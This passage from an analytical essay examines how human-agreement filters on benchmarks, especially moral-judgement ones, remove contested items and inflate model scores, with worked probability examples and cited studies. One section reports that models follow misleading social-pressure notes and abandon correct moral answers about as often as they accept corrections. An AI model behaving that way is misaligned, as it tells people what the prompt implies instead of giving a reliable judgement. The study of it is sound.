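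The annotators rejected 11% of their own combinations of label and reason. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own reason for it, and 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%) had at least one such label. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed combinations that their own writers had rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only combinations that at least two of the other three annotators had accepted. Part of the rise to 0.69 is automatic, because removing labels that colleagues reject leaves labels that more people support.

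The average number of different labels per pair fell from 1.76 before the review to 1.50 after self-review and 1.28 after review by colleagues, so some variation remained. The researchers drew their pairs from a collection chosen for disagreement, so the 37.6% is not a general error rate. They had not tried the method on other tasks, so its performance on moral items is unknown.

Reviewing reasons also takes time. The four annotators spent about 41 hours each, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per pair. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether a program could find the likely errors. GPT-4, which could read the written reasons, ranked the labels by how suspicious they looked. Of its top 100, 46 were errors, almost as many as the 47 found by counting fellow annotators' approvals. Most of the other 54 were valid labels on pairs with more than one valid answer, so deleting all 100 would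 have removed nearly as much real variation as error.

### A fire, a drawer and a meal

Three invented items from earlier, all with the machine label "wrong", show how the steps would work.

Validators reject the label "wrong" for "I woke my neighbour at three in the morning because her kitchen was on fire", and their reasons all mention the danger. None of them asks for more information, and nobody can give a sensible reason for calling the act wrong. More validators would almost certainly agree. The item is mislabelled, so the builder can correct the answer key. If one validator had clicked "wrong" by accident, their written reason would probably have revealed the mistake.

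On the item about the two hundred euros in the sister's drawer, one validator writes "that's stealing" and two write that the speaker was probably fetching money the sister had kept safe. They are imagining different events, and when asked what information is missing, all three ask whose money it was. The benchmark builder can then write two versions, one where the money belongs to the sister and one where it belongs to the speaker, and collect new votes on both. If people agree within each version, the original was unclear. Collecting more votes on the original text would mostly measure how many readers imagine a theft.

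For "I eat meat, although I could stay healthy without it", one validator says it is wrong to kill an animal for a pleasant meal, and two answer that people may use animals for food. They agree on what happened and ask for no further facts. The item is contested because each side sees how the other's reason supports its verdict, but nobody changes their mind. More validators won't settle the question, but they will show how opinion is divided. With 100 randomly chosen validators, the estimated endorsement share has a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points.

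### Where the diagnosis fails

Reviewing reasons works less well when the reviewers share an outlook. In one VariErr pair, the first sentence is that a newspaper might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second is that it can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction and later rejected that answer, but two of the other three accepted it. Reviewers can also reject a sound reason. If three validators eat meat and one doesn't, the three may reject the fourth's reason because they dislike its conclusion. The builder should ask whether the reason supports the verdict, and keep that question separate from whether the reviewer agrees.

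A withdrawn verdict is also harder to interpret in ethics. Someone who changes their verdict after noticing an overlooked "not" has corrected an error, but someone who changes it after reading a colleague's argument about animal suffering may not have made one.

Using the VariErr data, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that what counts as an error also depends on the standard. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs than for others. When they counted only labels that the annotators themselves later rejected, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs. Annotators still stood by many of their answers that departed from the consensus. The first comparison is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous pairs from the same annotations.

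Chew and colleagues propose checking who accepts whose labels to decide which standard suits a dataset. If acceptance varies mainly from item to item, the items probably differ in difficulty, and a single answer may be reasonable. If certain pairs of annotators consistently accept each other's labels and reject other people's, the annotators probably hold different but coherent views. The check requires many judgements from the same people, so it can't explain disagreement on a single item with three votes.

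The hardest cases are moral disputes that are also disputes about facts. Take the item "I voted to bring back the death penalty for murder." One validator calls the vote wrong, saying that executions don't prevent murders, and another defends it, saying that they do. They seem to disagree about a fact, but adding details about the speaker's situation can't settle it. The builder could add "Assume that executions prevent murders" and ask again. A validator who then accepts the vote was disagreeing about the effects, while one who still rejects it objects to execution itself. Some validators will object on both grounds, and others will refuse the assumption because they think it is false. The new item is also about a hypothetical world, so a model's answer to it may not match its answer to the original.

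## How does a filter change the mix of items and the score?

A filter uses only the vote counts, not the reasons for the votes. A builder who knows or assumes what share of people would agree with each label can therefore use simple probability to predict which items the filter will keep and how much a model's score will rise without any change to the model.

### The chance that an item survives

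Suppose a builder draws three validators at random from the population that the endorsement share p describes, and each judges the item alone. Each one agrees with the machine label with probability p, so all three agree with probability p³. Exactly two agree with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three may be the dissenter. A confirmation rule that requires a majority keeps the item in both cases, and the chance of survival is

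p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If the confirmation rule requires all three validators to confirm the label, the chance of keeping an item is p³. An agreement rule that requires unanimity also keeps items whose label all three reject, which raises the chance to p³ + (1 − p)³.

| Endorsement share p | A majority confirms the label | All three confirm the label | All three agree, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
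| 0.5 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 0.7 | 78.4% | 34.3% | 37.0% |
| 0.9 | 97.2% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

Majority confirmation exaggerates the existing majority, so a label that 70% of people endorse survives 78% of the time. Unanimous confirmation is strict with every item, and deletes more than a quarter of those whose label 90% of people endorse. The agreement rule treats a label that 10% of people endorse the same as one that 90% endorse, so it keeps 73% of the items whose label 90% of people reject.

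### A thousand invented items

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 items with two possible answers each, and p is the share of people who would endorse an item's machine label. Of these items, 600 are clear (p = 0.95), 300 are contested (p = 0.6) and 100 are mislabelled (p = 0.1). The table gives the expected number of items left under three confirmation rules, rounded to whole items.

| | Before filtering | Two of three confirm | Three of three confirm | Five of five confirm |
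|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 596 | 514 | 464 |
| Contested | 300 | 194 | 65 | 23 |
| Mislabelled | 100 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 793 | 579 | 488 |
| Contested share | 30% | 25% | 11% | 5% |

The majority rule removes 97 of the 100 mislabelled items and only four clear ones, but it also removes 106 contested items. Requiring unanimity catches the last three mislabelled items but also removes another 130 contested and 81 clear ones. Contested items make up 56% of the 421 that the unanimous rule removes, and a builder who described all 421 as errors in the machine's labels would be right about 100 of them.

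The benchmark starts with two clear items for every contested one. Each validator who must agree for an item to be kept multiplies that ratio by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. The ratio is therefore about eight to one with three unanimous validators and about twenty to one with five.

A larger panel doesn't have this effect if the rule requires only a majority. When three of five validators must agree, about 205 contested items remain, compared with 194 when two of three must agree, because a larger panel detects a 60% majority more reliably. Readers therefore need to know the threshold, as well as the number of validators per item, to tell whether the contested items are still there.

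### Unanimous by luck

The unanimous rule keeps 65 contested items and 514 clear ones. All three raters confirmed the label on every one of these items, so the two groups have identical voting records, even though 40% of the population would reject the label on each contested item. Of the other contested items, 19 received three votes against the label and 216 received split votes.

*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) gives a way to estimate how many items annotators agreed on only by chance. It divides items into easy ones, on which annotators always agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator in effect tosses a coin. A benchmark builder can't observe which type an item is, but can count the disagreements, which come only from hard items, and use that count to estimate how many other hard items ended in agreement.

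In a worked case from Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, two annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 900. If each annotator labels hard items by flipping a fair coin, the two agree on half of those items by chance, so the 100 disagreements suggest about 100 chance agreements as well. Allowing for random variation, the upper limit on chance agreements is 125 with 95% confidence, or 13.8% of the agreed items. A third annotator would lower the limit to 7.7%. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is a poor guide to the share of hard items among the agreed ones. Kappa is 0.8 with two annotators, which most researchers would accept, but five annotators with a lower kappa of about 0.64 can produce 660 unanimous items of which at most 5% are hard.

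The hidden items also make comparisons between models less reliable. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that two models that do equally well on the easy items and guess on the hard ones could differ by up to 35 correct answers out of 900 by chance.

A coin toss is a fair first description of how an undecided annotator votes, and the researchers had seen annotators withdraw some of their own labels a few weeks later. It fits moral disagreement less well, because someone who thinks eating meat is wrong will probably say so again next month. The arithmetic is the same in both cases when each person votes only once. But treating the 40% who reject a label as noise assumes that they are undecided, when they may consistently hold a different view.

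### Where the ten extra points come from

Suppose a model matches the label on 98% of the clear items, 70% of the contested ones and 50% of the mislabelled ones. On the full benchmark it matches 588 + 210 + 50 = 848 labels and scores 84.8%. If its chance of matching an item within a group doesn't depend on how the validators voted on that item, the same answers score 91.0% after majority confirmation, 94.9% after unanimous confirmation, and 96.7% after unanimous confirmation by five validators.

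Some of this rise is a repair to the benchmark. A builder who could identify the 100 mislabelled items and deleted only those would be left with 900 items, and the model would score 798/900, or 88.7%. That accounts for about four of the ten points between 84.8% and 94.9%. The other six are score inflation, since they come from having fewer contested items in the mix. With c for the contested share and m for the mislabelled share, the model's score is

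0.98 − 0.28c − 0.48m.

The score rises by 0.28 points for every percentage point of the mix that shifts from contested to clear items. Removing only the mislabelled items leaves the contested share, c, at 33.3%, while the unanimous rule leaves it at 11.2%. This difference of 22.1 percentage points accounts for the missing 6.2 points. The majority rule inflates the score less, by 2.3 points out of 6.2.

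Whether the six-point rise is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman would test only on items people agree on. They argue that systems can't be compared fairly on hard cases, because nobody can establish the right label for those cases. A builder who shares their aim wants the model's score on clear items, which is 98%, and the filtered 94.9% understates it. The rise is inflation when someone presents 94.9% as the model's performance on the situations the benchmark originally set out to cover, since people disagree about three in ten of those.

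A builder can separate the two effects if the deleted items remain available with some record of their type. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how human annotators reviewed SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, and kept 500 samples that they found sound. The best open-source system scored twice as high on the new set as it had on the original. Some of the original tasks had been impossible, so some rise was expected, but a larger share of easy tasks would also have raised the score. The verified set has 196 tasks estimated to take less than 15 minutes and 45 estimated to take more than an hour. OpenAI released the annotations for the whole original test set, including the difficulty estimates, so anyone can compare a system's results within one band of difficulty before and after the filtering.

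The same adjustment works on the invented benchmark. Weighting the model's scores on clear and contested survivors by their original numbers, 600 and 300, gives (600 × 98% + 300 × 70%)/900, which is 88.7% again. The adjustment requires knowing which survivors are contested, which can't be determined from three matching votes. Human review also doesn't guarantee that the kept items are sound. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports serious flaws in the verified set.

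### When validators don't judge independently

These figures assume that the validators are a random sample of the relevant population, that none of them is influenced by the others or by the machine label, and that every item in a group has the same p. Benchmark projects often break these assumptions. For instance, recruiting validators in one country gives that country's p, which may differ from the p of the people who will use the model.

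A filter is weaker than it looks when validators influence one another. In the extreme case, two validators copy the third, so every vote is unanimous but reflects only one person's opinion. The chance of three confirmations is then p instead of p³. About 760 of the 1,000 items survive, and the published votes would show perfect agreement on all of them. They include 180 contested and 10 mislabelled items, and the model scores 90.7%.

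Showing validators the machine label has a similar effect, because it moves their votes towards the label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how large this shift can be. Crowdworkers marked the themes in 200 excerpts from New York conversations about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 tags such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people worked on each excerpt. Some groups saw only the text, while others also saw GPT-4's suggested tags, either as a line of text or already highlighted on the form. The table shows what share of GPT-4's tags the workers also applied.

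| Workers who had to apply the tag | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

These percentages are, in effect, survival rates under three confirmation rules. Seeing the suggestions doubled the share of tags that a majority confirmed and more than tripled the share that all five workers confirmed. One tag, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19. The workers who saw suggestions weren't rushing, since they took no less time than the others, and they failed simple comprehension checks about as often. Some of the extra agreement may have been an improvement, because a suggestion can point out a theme that a worker had missed. But the study has no independent standard for telling whether workers were helped by the suggestions or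 just deferred to them.

The size of the effect could be different for moral verdicts than for themes in a conversation. Suppose that seeing the label "wrong" raises agreement from 60% to 80% on contested items and from 10% to 40% on mislabelled ones. A filter that requires all three validators to confirm the label would then keep 154 contested items instead of 65, and six mislabelled ones instead of none. It would change the mix less, so the score would rise less, but it would certify more labels that people wouldn't give without seeing them first.

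The first column of the table also gives some evidence against the assumption that all items in a group have the same p. If every tag had p = 0.45, a majority of five independent workers would confirm 41% of them, close to the observed 40%. But only 13% would get at least four votes and 2% all five, compared with the observed 24% and 8%. The most likely reason is that some tags had far more support than others, although workers with a shared outlook would produce a similar pattern.

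When support varies within a group, the filter also changes the mix of items in that group. Suppose half of the 300 contested items have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.9, which keeps the average at 0.6. Unanimous confirmation now keeps about 113 items, of which 109 come from the half that people mostly endorse, so the remaining items are barely contested. If the model also does better where people agree more, the filter raises its score within the group as well as by shrinking the group, and the formula above understates the inflation. Tang and Qu measured a related effect on grammar items, where the pairs that a model-based filter flagged were also unusually hard for the models under test.

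### Why the labelling model scores 100%

Filtering doesn't change the score of a model that is tested against its own answers. Suppose a benchmark's labels are one model's answers, and the builder deletes every item whose label people don't confirm. The filter doesn't change the labels on the items it keeps, so those labels are still the model's answers. If the model repeats its answers when it takes the test, it scores 100%.

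This proof holds however the validators voted. In the invented benchmark, most people contradict the labeller on 100 items and four in ten contradict it on another 300. It still scores 100% before the filter, after majority confirmation and after unanimous confirmation, because the builder used its answers as the key. A much worse labeller, whose answers people reject on 900 items out of 1,000, would also score 100% on the 100 that are left.

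This result holds only if the model answers consistently and the labels are its own verdicts. A model that gives its original answer only 97% of the time would score about 97%. When a benchmark's builder chooses the answer and asks a model to write a scenario to fit it, as Scherrer and colleagues did with GPT-4, the model may later give a different answer when judging that scenario.

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, makes the general argument about search engines, which researchers score by comparing their results with a list of documents judged relevant. No system can score higher than the list itself would if someone submitted it as an entry, and a system that finds a relevant document missing from the list loses credit for it. If a language model writes the list, a better model will therefore look worse than the one that wrote it. Soboroff allows an exception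 where the judging model has information that the tested systems lack, such as human judgements on the same searches.

Deleting the items on which people contradict the labeller removes the items that could have shown that a model is better than the labeller. A model that gives the majority's answer on every item would score 90% on the full benchmark, because it disagrees with the 100 wrong labels, and 99.6% after majority confirmation. The filter brings the model's score close to the labeller's but can never raise it higher.

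Experiments on search engines illustrate such circularity. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a system that used a language-model evaluator internally and scored 0.81 with a language-model evaluator but 0.63 with human judges. When the researchers used one evaluator, UMBRELA, both to reorder the systems' results and to score them, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The paper treats those scores as invalid.

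Filters can also put a model at a disadvantage. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined a method that uses a model to select difficult examples. The selecting model fell in the ranking in almost all cases, and stronger models selected examples on which human annotators agreed less. By contrast, a confirmation rule applied to a model's own labels favours that model and the items on which people agree.

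### Deleting a label or correcting it

If the builder keeps the rejected items and replaces their labels with the validators' majority verdict, the guarantee no longer holds, and the labelling model's score equals the share of its labels that the validators confirmed. The second model in the table is the one that scored 84.8% on the original key.

| What the builder does | Items left | Labelling model | Second model |
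|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything as it is | 1,000 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Deletes items that a majority of three doesn't confirm | 793 | 100% | 91.0% |
| Deletes items that three of three don't confirm | 579 | 100% | 94.9% |
| Replaces rejected labels with the verdict of three validators | 1,000 | 79.3% | 80.2% |
| Replaces only the labels that most of the population rejects | 1,000 | 90.0% | 84.8% |

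Relabelling with three validators even puts the second model slightly ahead, but only because the panel is so small. The three validators overturn 106 contested labels that 60% of the population would have endorsed, and the labelling model loses credit for each one. If the builder could ask everyone, only the 100 mislabelled items would change, and the labelling model would lead by about five points. Relabelling is fairer than deletion only if there are enough votes to find the majority view, and a single label on a contested item still leaves out the minority view.

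The last row also casts doubt on whether the second model's four-point gain from deleting the 100 mislabelled items was a legitimate repair. Correcting those labels instead leaves its score unchanged at 84.8%. There are two possible answers, so a model that matches the wrong label half the time also matches the right one half the time. Deleting the items raised the score to 88.7% because the model does badly on them with either set of labels. The unanimous filter inflates this model's score by six points compared with deleting only the mislabelled items, and by the full ten compared with correcting them.

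Correcting labels can also change the ranking of real models. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared nine models on test sets before and after experts corrected the labels. DeBERTa-v3, an older, smaller language model that the researchers trained for the task, went from second best to second worst.

### Agreement measured after filtering

Builders often report how well people agree with the labels in the finished benchmark. If items are kept only after unanimous confirmation, the votes used to select them agree with the label on 100% of the remaining items, however bad the original labels were. New validators would give a more realistic figure. On the 579 items left in the invented benchmark, a new validator would agree with the label 91% of the time, and three new validators would unanimously confirm only about 455 of the items. The 91% covers only labels that people had already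 approved once, so the machine's labelling as a whole is measured by agreement on the original 1,000 items, which is 76%.

Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025), in *MUCH*, give figures that show the difference on a real benchmark, though one about facts. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, mark each claim in 6,448 short machine-written answers as correct or incorrect, and kept the 4,873 answers on which the models agreed about every claim. The kappa between two human annotators was 0.797 on a sample from before the filtering and 0.922 on a sample from after it. It rose because the filter had removed answers that the annotators, too, would have disagreed about, not because they had become more careful.

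Dentan and colleagues compared machine and human labels only on the filtered set, where kappa was 0.821 with one annotator and 0.848 with the other. These are good results for the published labels, but they don't measure how good the models' labels were on the 39% of claims that the filter removed, which came from answers where the two models disagreed on at least one claim. The filter also removed long answers much more often than short ones, since every extra claim is another chance for the models to disagree. The published totals imply that the removed answers averaged about 8.5 claims and the kept ones 4.3.

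A filter can raise agreement without leaving only trivial items. *PADMÉ* (2026), which builds data for testing automatic evaluators of AI agents, used language-model judges as its filter and asked three people to rate their confidence in each of 150 comparisons. Filtering raised the agreement between labels, but the people were not significantly more confident about the comparisons it kept than about those it removed. Their average confidence in the comparisons it kept was 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 2. With 150 comparisons, the test could have missed a moderate difference. Confidence also doesn't measure how contested a moral question is, because two people can be certain of opposite answers.

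To assess the machine's labels in a moral benchmark, readers need the agreement figure for all the items that validators saw, including those later deleted. A builder who has thrown away the votes on the rejected items cannot calculate that figure.

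## How much easier are the items that survive?

The ten-point rise in the invented benchmark came from assumed scores on clear and contested items. Measuring the effect on real data requires a benchmark with human votes on every item, including those a filter would delete, and a set of models to score before and after filtering. The closest experiments use grammar and offensive language, not moral questions. Research on moral dilemmas has mostly compared how models answer dilemmas that people agree on and dilemmas that divide people.

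### Grammar pairs that a model would delete

Tang and Qu used two collections of sentence pairs whose builders had released every judge's choice. The English collection has 348 pairs with about 20 judges each, and the Quebec French collection has 1,693 pairs with 12 judges each. The answer key marks one sentence in each pair as acceptable, and the share of judges who chose that sentence estimates the endorsement share, p. In 19 English pairs and 112 French pairs, no more than half of the judges chose the marked sentence.

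The main filter was a language model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5 and flagged a pair if the sentence in the key did not get the higher rating. Ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters then took the test, and a model got a pair right if it gave the key's sentence the higher probability. To keep wrong labels out of the comparison, the researchers looked only at pairs that most judges supported and calculated

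Δ = accuracy on flagged pairs − accuracy on the other pairs.

Averaged over the ten models, Δ was −18.9 points (95% confidence interval −22.1 to −15.8). Doubtful labels don't explain much of this, because a gap of 16.4 points remained among pairs that at least three quarters of the judges supported. Six other filters, built from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, produced gaps of 18.2 to 32.1 points. All ten models did worse on the flagged pairs with every filter.

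Deleting every pair the main filter flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs left it unchanged. In the French collection, the filter removed 426 pairs, including 341 where most judges agreed with the label. The filter kept 27 of the 112 pairs whose labels lacked majority support.

One of the French pairs contrasts "copinages" with the English word "plugs" in otherwise identical sentences about a broadcast. Eleven of the 12 judges chose "copinages", the keyed answer. Eight of the ten models preferred "plugs", and six of the seven filters flagged the pair. Deleting it would remove an error that most of the models make but almost none of the judges do. Tang and Qu suggest that the filtering and tested models share such preferences because they learned from similar text, but their data show only that the errors coincide.

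### When people do the flagging

Human filtering could have the same effect if the items people reject are also hard for models. To check this, Tang and Qu drew judges at random, let them flag pairs, and used the remaining judges to decide which pairs had majority support. Among the supported pairs, those that a single judge flagged were 13.7 points harder for the models than the rest, and those that a majority of three judges flagged were 21.7 points harder. Tang and Qu added this comparison after seeing their main result, so they treat it as exploratory.

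Keeping a pair only when two of three judges choose the key's sentence is a confirmation rule, like the one Scherrer and colleagues used for GPT-4's moral scenarios. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much such a rule inflates scores. If a filter removes a share f of the items, and a model's accuracy on them is d points lower than on the rest, deletion raises its score by

f × d.

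| Who flags the pairs | Supported pairs flagged | Gap in accuracy | Implied rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 11.4% | 13.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Majority of three judges | 5.9% | 21.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.4% | 19.5 points | 3.8 points |

The three judges flagged harder pairs than the single judge did, but only about half as many, so the two rises are similar. All three figures leave out pairs whose labels most people reject. Removing those pairs also raises scores, because the models often got them wrong. This is partly why the measured rise for the model-based filter was 5.6 points rather than 3.8.

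A rise of one or two points is small compared with the ten points in the invented benchmark, but the grammar data contained few disputed items. Judges agreed with the answer key on about 94% of the pairs, whereas three annotators agreed unanimously on only about half of the everyday dilemmas that Shafiei and colleagues studied. The grammar estimate also applies only to filtering by majority vote, and requiring unanimity would delete many more pairs.

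Filtering barely changed the order of the ten models. At most two of the 45 pairs switched order between the unfiltered set, the set filtered by people and the set filtered by the language model. A filtered benchmark may therefore work almost as well for deciding which of two models is better. But it could mislead a researcher who reports that a model has nearly mastered the task, because filtering raises the score and removes some of the items the model still fails.

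The two kinds of filter gave different scores only in French, where every model scored higher after the model-based filter, by 3.4 points on average. In English, where the model-based filter removed only 31 pairs, the averages were equal. The researchers then repeated the experiment on 756 Dutch pairs, having fixed the filter, models and criteria in advance, and the averages were nearly equal. The flagged Dutch pairs were 13.4 points harder, and deleting them raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random deletion. The effect appeared in all three languages, but its size depended heavily on how many pairs the filter removed.

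The tested models are small by current standards. A stronger model might get most of the flagged pairs right, which would leave less room for deletion to raise its score.

### Offensive tweets, sorted by agreement

Offensive language is closer to moral judgement than grammar is, and people disagree about more of its items. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, collected five judgements on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. They chose tweets that were likely to vary in difficulty. The five annotators were unanimous on about 43% of them and split three to two on about 28%.

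The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on tweets with at least four matching judgements and tested it separately at each level of agreement. They then collected new judgements on 1,173 test tweets from OffensEval 2020, a competition in which most systems had scored above 0.90, and recalculated the results of 81 systems. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of offensive tweets that a system catches with the share of the tweets it flags that are offensive. The maximum score is 1.

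| Annotators who agreed | BERT on the new tweets | Average of 81 OffensEval systems |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| Four of five | 0.768 | 0.817 |
| Three of five | 0.574 | 0.656 |

The annotators were unanimous on 887 of the 1,173 OffensEval tweets, or 76%. If F1 scores averaged like percentages, which they do only roughly, the systems' overall score on this sample would be about 0.88. Deleting the 286 disputed tweets would raise it to about 0.92, and a test with equal numbers of tweets from each level of agreement would lower it to about 0.80. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that the competition's high scores are probably due in large part to the high share of undisputed tweets. That share could have arisen without the competition's organisers filtering out disputed tweets, since the researchers estimate that people would also be unanimous on about 69% of the 400,000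 tweets from which they drew their own sample.

Some of the drop on disputed tweets is the fault of the answer key. Suppose 60% of people would call a tweet offensive and five annotators split three to two. The chance that the three are on the side of the 60% is

p³(1 − p)² / [p³(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p)³] = p = 0.6.

A system that always agreed with most people would match only 60% of the labels on narrowly split items, compared with 88% when the five annotators are unanimous on the same kind of tweet. A low score on these split items can therefore mean that the system misjudges them, that the panel was too small to identify the majority view, or both.

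Even on split tweets, the majority's label follows a pattern that a classifier can learn. BERT reached an F1 of 0.639 when Leonardelli and colleagues trained it only on three-to-two tweets, but 0.505 when they replaced those labels with random ones. This is evidence against treating the votes on such items as coin tosses, as Beigman Klebanov and Beigman did in their model of hard cases. Some annotators in the minority may instead have misread the tweet.

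### Easier for people too

The items that survive a filter can also be easier for people to agree on. In the factual benchmark MUCH, human agreement rose from a kappa of 0.797 before filtering to 0.922 after, though the two figures come from different random samples of 511 and 865 claims. The filter relied on agreement between two models, so no human had rejected the deleted answers.

Dentan and colleagues removed the ambiguous claims so that unreliable labels would not distort later comparisons. They had already dropped the option to mark a claim as neutral, because it caused most of the disagreements, and had every claim labelled again as correct or incorrect. Moral benchmarks that offer only "wrong" and "not wrong" also force validators to pick a side, even when they think the answer depends on a missing fact.

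MUCH tests methods for detecting when a language model is likely to be wrong. It offers good evidence that filtering can leave items on which people agree more. But Dentan and colleagues scored the methods only on the filtered data, so they did not measure how much easier those items are for the systems under test. The best method caught fewer than half of the false claims when allowed to wrongly flag one true claim in ten, which shows that a filtered benchmark can remain difficult.

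### Moral dilemmas that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison across levels of agreement for moral questions. To build its Moral Dilemma Dataset, the researchers started with 22,451 posts from r/AITA and had GPT-4o-mini retell each one without the forum's usual phrasing. They kept only the retellings that the model never identified as coming from the forum, to reduce the chance that a tested model would recall the thread. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements of whether the poster's behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable, an average of 32 per dilemma.

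The researchers grouped the dilemmas into five bands of nearly equal size, from those on which 50–60% of commenters gave the same verdict to those on which 90–100% did. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgements, with settings that let its answers vary. Their measure is the absolute difference between the two shares of "acceptable" verdicts:

Δ = |human share − model share|.

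OpenAI's GPT models came closest to people's judgments on dilemmas where people largely agreed. The average gap between the share of people who called an act acceptable and the share of a model's answers that did was 0.25 over the whole dataset and about 0.34 on the most evenly split dilemmas. A gap of 0.34 would occur if 16 of 32 people called an act acceptable and a model did so in 27 of 32 answers. A mixture of answers from several models had slightly smaller gaps, 0.22 overall and about 0.30 near an even split. On the most divisive dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

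Part of this pattern follows from the measure. A model that always gives the majority's verdict has a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. When people split evenly, any model that never varies its answer has a gap of 0.50, while a fair coin tossed 32 times would have an average gap of only 0.07. A gap of 0.34 therefore means that the GPT models varied their answers somewhat, but much less than a group of people would.

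Randomness settings matter for the same reason. When Russo and colleagues minimized randomness, every model's gap grew, and GPT-4o-mini's went from 0.25 to 0.34. Presumably the model's moral leanings stayed the same and its answers only became more consistent.

Whether a large gap is a defect depends on how the model is used. A person who thinks the poster behaved well will probably say so all 32 times, and we don't expect one person's answers to represent the public. The gap matters more for a model that advises millions of people, because it could give nearly all of them the same side of an evenly divided question.

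People and models also gave different reasons for their verdicts. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in both groups' explanations into 60 types, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The ten most common types made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's, and the difference in variety was largest on the most divisive dilemmas. When the researchers gave a model a different set of values to consider for each answer, sampled from people's explanations on similar topics, the average gap fell to 0.08. Much of the gap therefore comes from how researchers ordinarily ask the question. However, the sampled values came from the same dataset, so the models received information about the people they were compared with.

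### From uncertain models to decisive ones

Contested items can also test whether a model can detect that people disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with the roughly 1,000 disputed Reddit posts in ETHICS, using each model's uncertainty about its verdict as an estimate of how controversial the post was. They calculated how often a randomly chosen disputed post got a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen clear-cut one, a figure known as AUROC. Guessing gives 50%, and the three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%.

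The best of them, RoBERTa-large, matched 90.4% of the labels on the ordinary test of everyday morality. A model could therefore score well on items that people agree on and still be poor at recognising the ones they dispute. The test doesn't measure whether models give good verdicts on disputed posts, because those posts have no labels. The models also date from 2018 and 2019, and the researchers had trained them on examples selected for agreement, so they had little chance to learn when to be unsure.

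In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues found that many models were uncertain on the high-ambiguity half of MoralChoice, choosing each of the two actions about equally often. Sauter and Schirmer later tested 22 models on 302 of the 680 scenarios in that half, asking each question 60 times and varying the wording and the order of the two actions. For 19 models, the median probability of choosing the rule-breaking action was below one half. For newer models from most developers, it tended to be below a quarter, so they usually kept to the rule even in scenarios written to have no obvious answer.

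The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, since Sauter and Schirmer's selection removed most of the scenarios about promises and kept most about killing, and a model might well be more decisive about killing. But the older models in their study answered the same 302 scenarios and were less inclined to follow the rules, so the selection can't explain the whole change.

Models that answered decisively did not always agree with people. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios and classed the responses to each as mostly for breaking the rule, mostly for keeping it, or divided. They classed the models' answers the same way. The closest-matching model from each of six developers fell into the same class as the people on 7 to 13 of the 20 scenarios.

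Adding a benefit, a description of suffering or a close relationship to the story also made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. People shifted by 8 to 12 points in the same direction, but a close relationship had the largest effect on them, while for most models an added benefit did. Deleting such scenarios because people disagree about them removes the chance to observe these differences. It may also make a decisive model look better than it should, because firm answers are easiest to defend on the items that remain.

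### A result that survived the removal of disputed items

Not every finding about models' moral judgement depends on the mix of items. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, studied how nine models respond to social pressure. They put a note before each question claiming, for instance, that leading experts or nearly all respondents had chosen Option B. Some notes pointed towards the benchmark's answer and others away from it. The researchers then compared two rates:

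A = share of wrong answers corrected after a helpful note / share of right answers abandoned after a misleading note.

A value above 1 means the model follows good advice more often than bad. The average was 1.58 on 1,000 factual questions but 1.04 on 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS, so on the moral questions the models followed good and bad advice about equally often.

To check whether ambiguous questions had caused this, Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions to which at least seven of the nine models had originally given the same answer. The published totals imply that this removed about a third of the moral questions and left 1,349. The average became 0.94 for moral questions and 1.77 for factual ones. The models abandoned right moral answers slightly less often, in 34.3% of cases instead of 37.1%. As with the grammar data, the filter changed the figures somewhat, but comparing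 them still supports the same conclusion.

This is only weak evidence that removing human-rejected items would be harmless, because the agreement is among models. The questions had also passed the human filters in ETHICS before Kim and Flanigan selected them, so both versions of the analysis lacked most of the items on which people were deeply divided.

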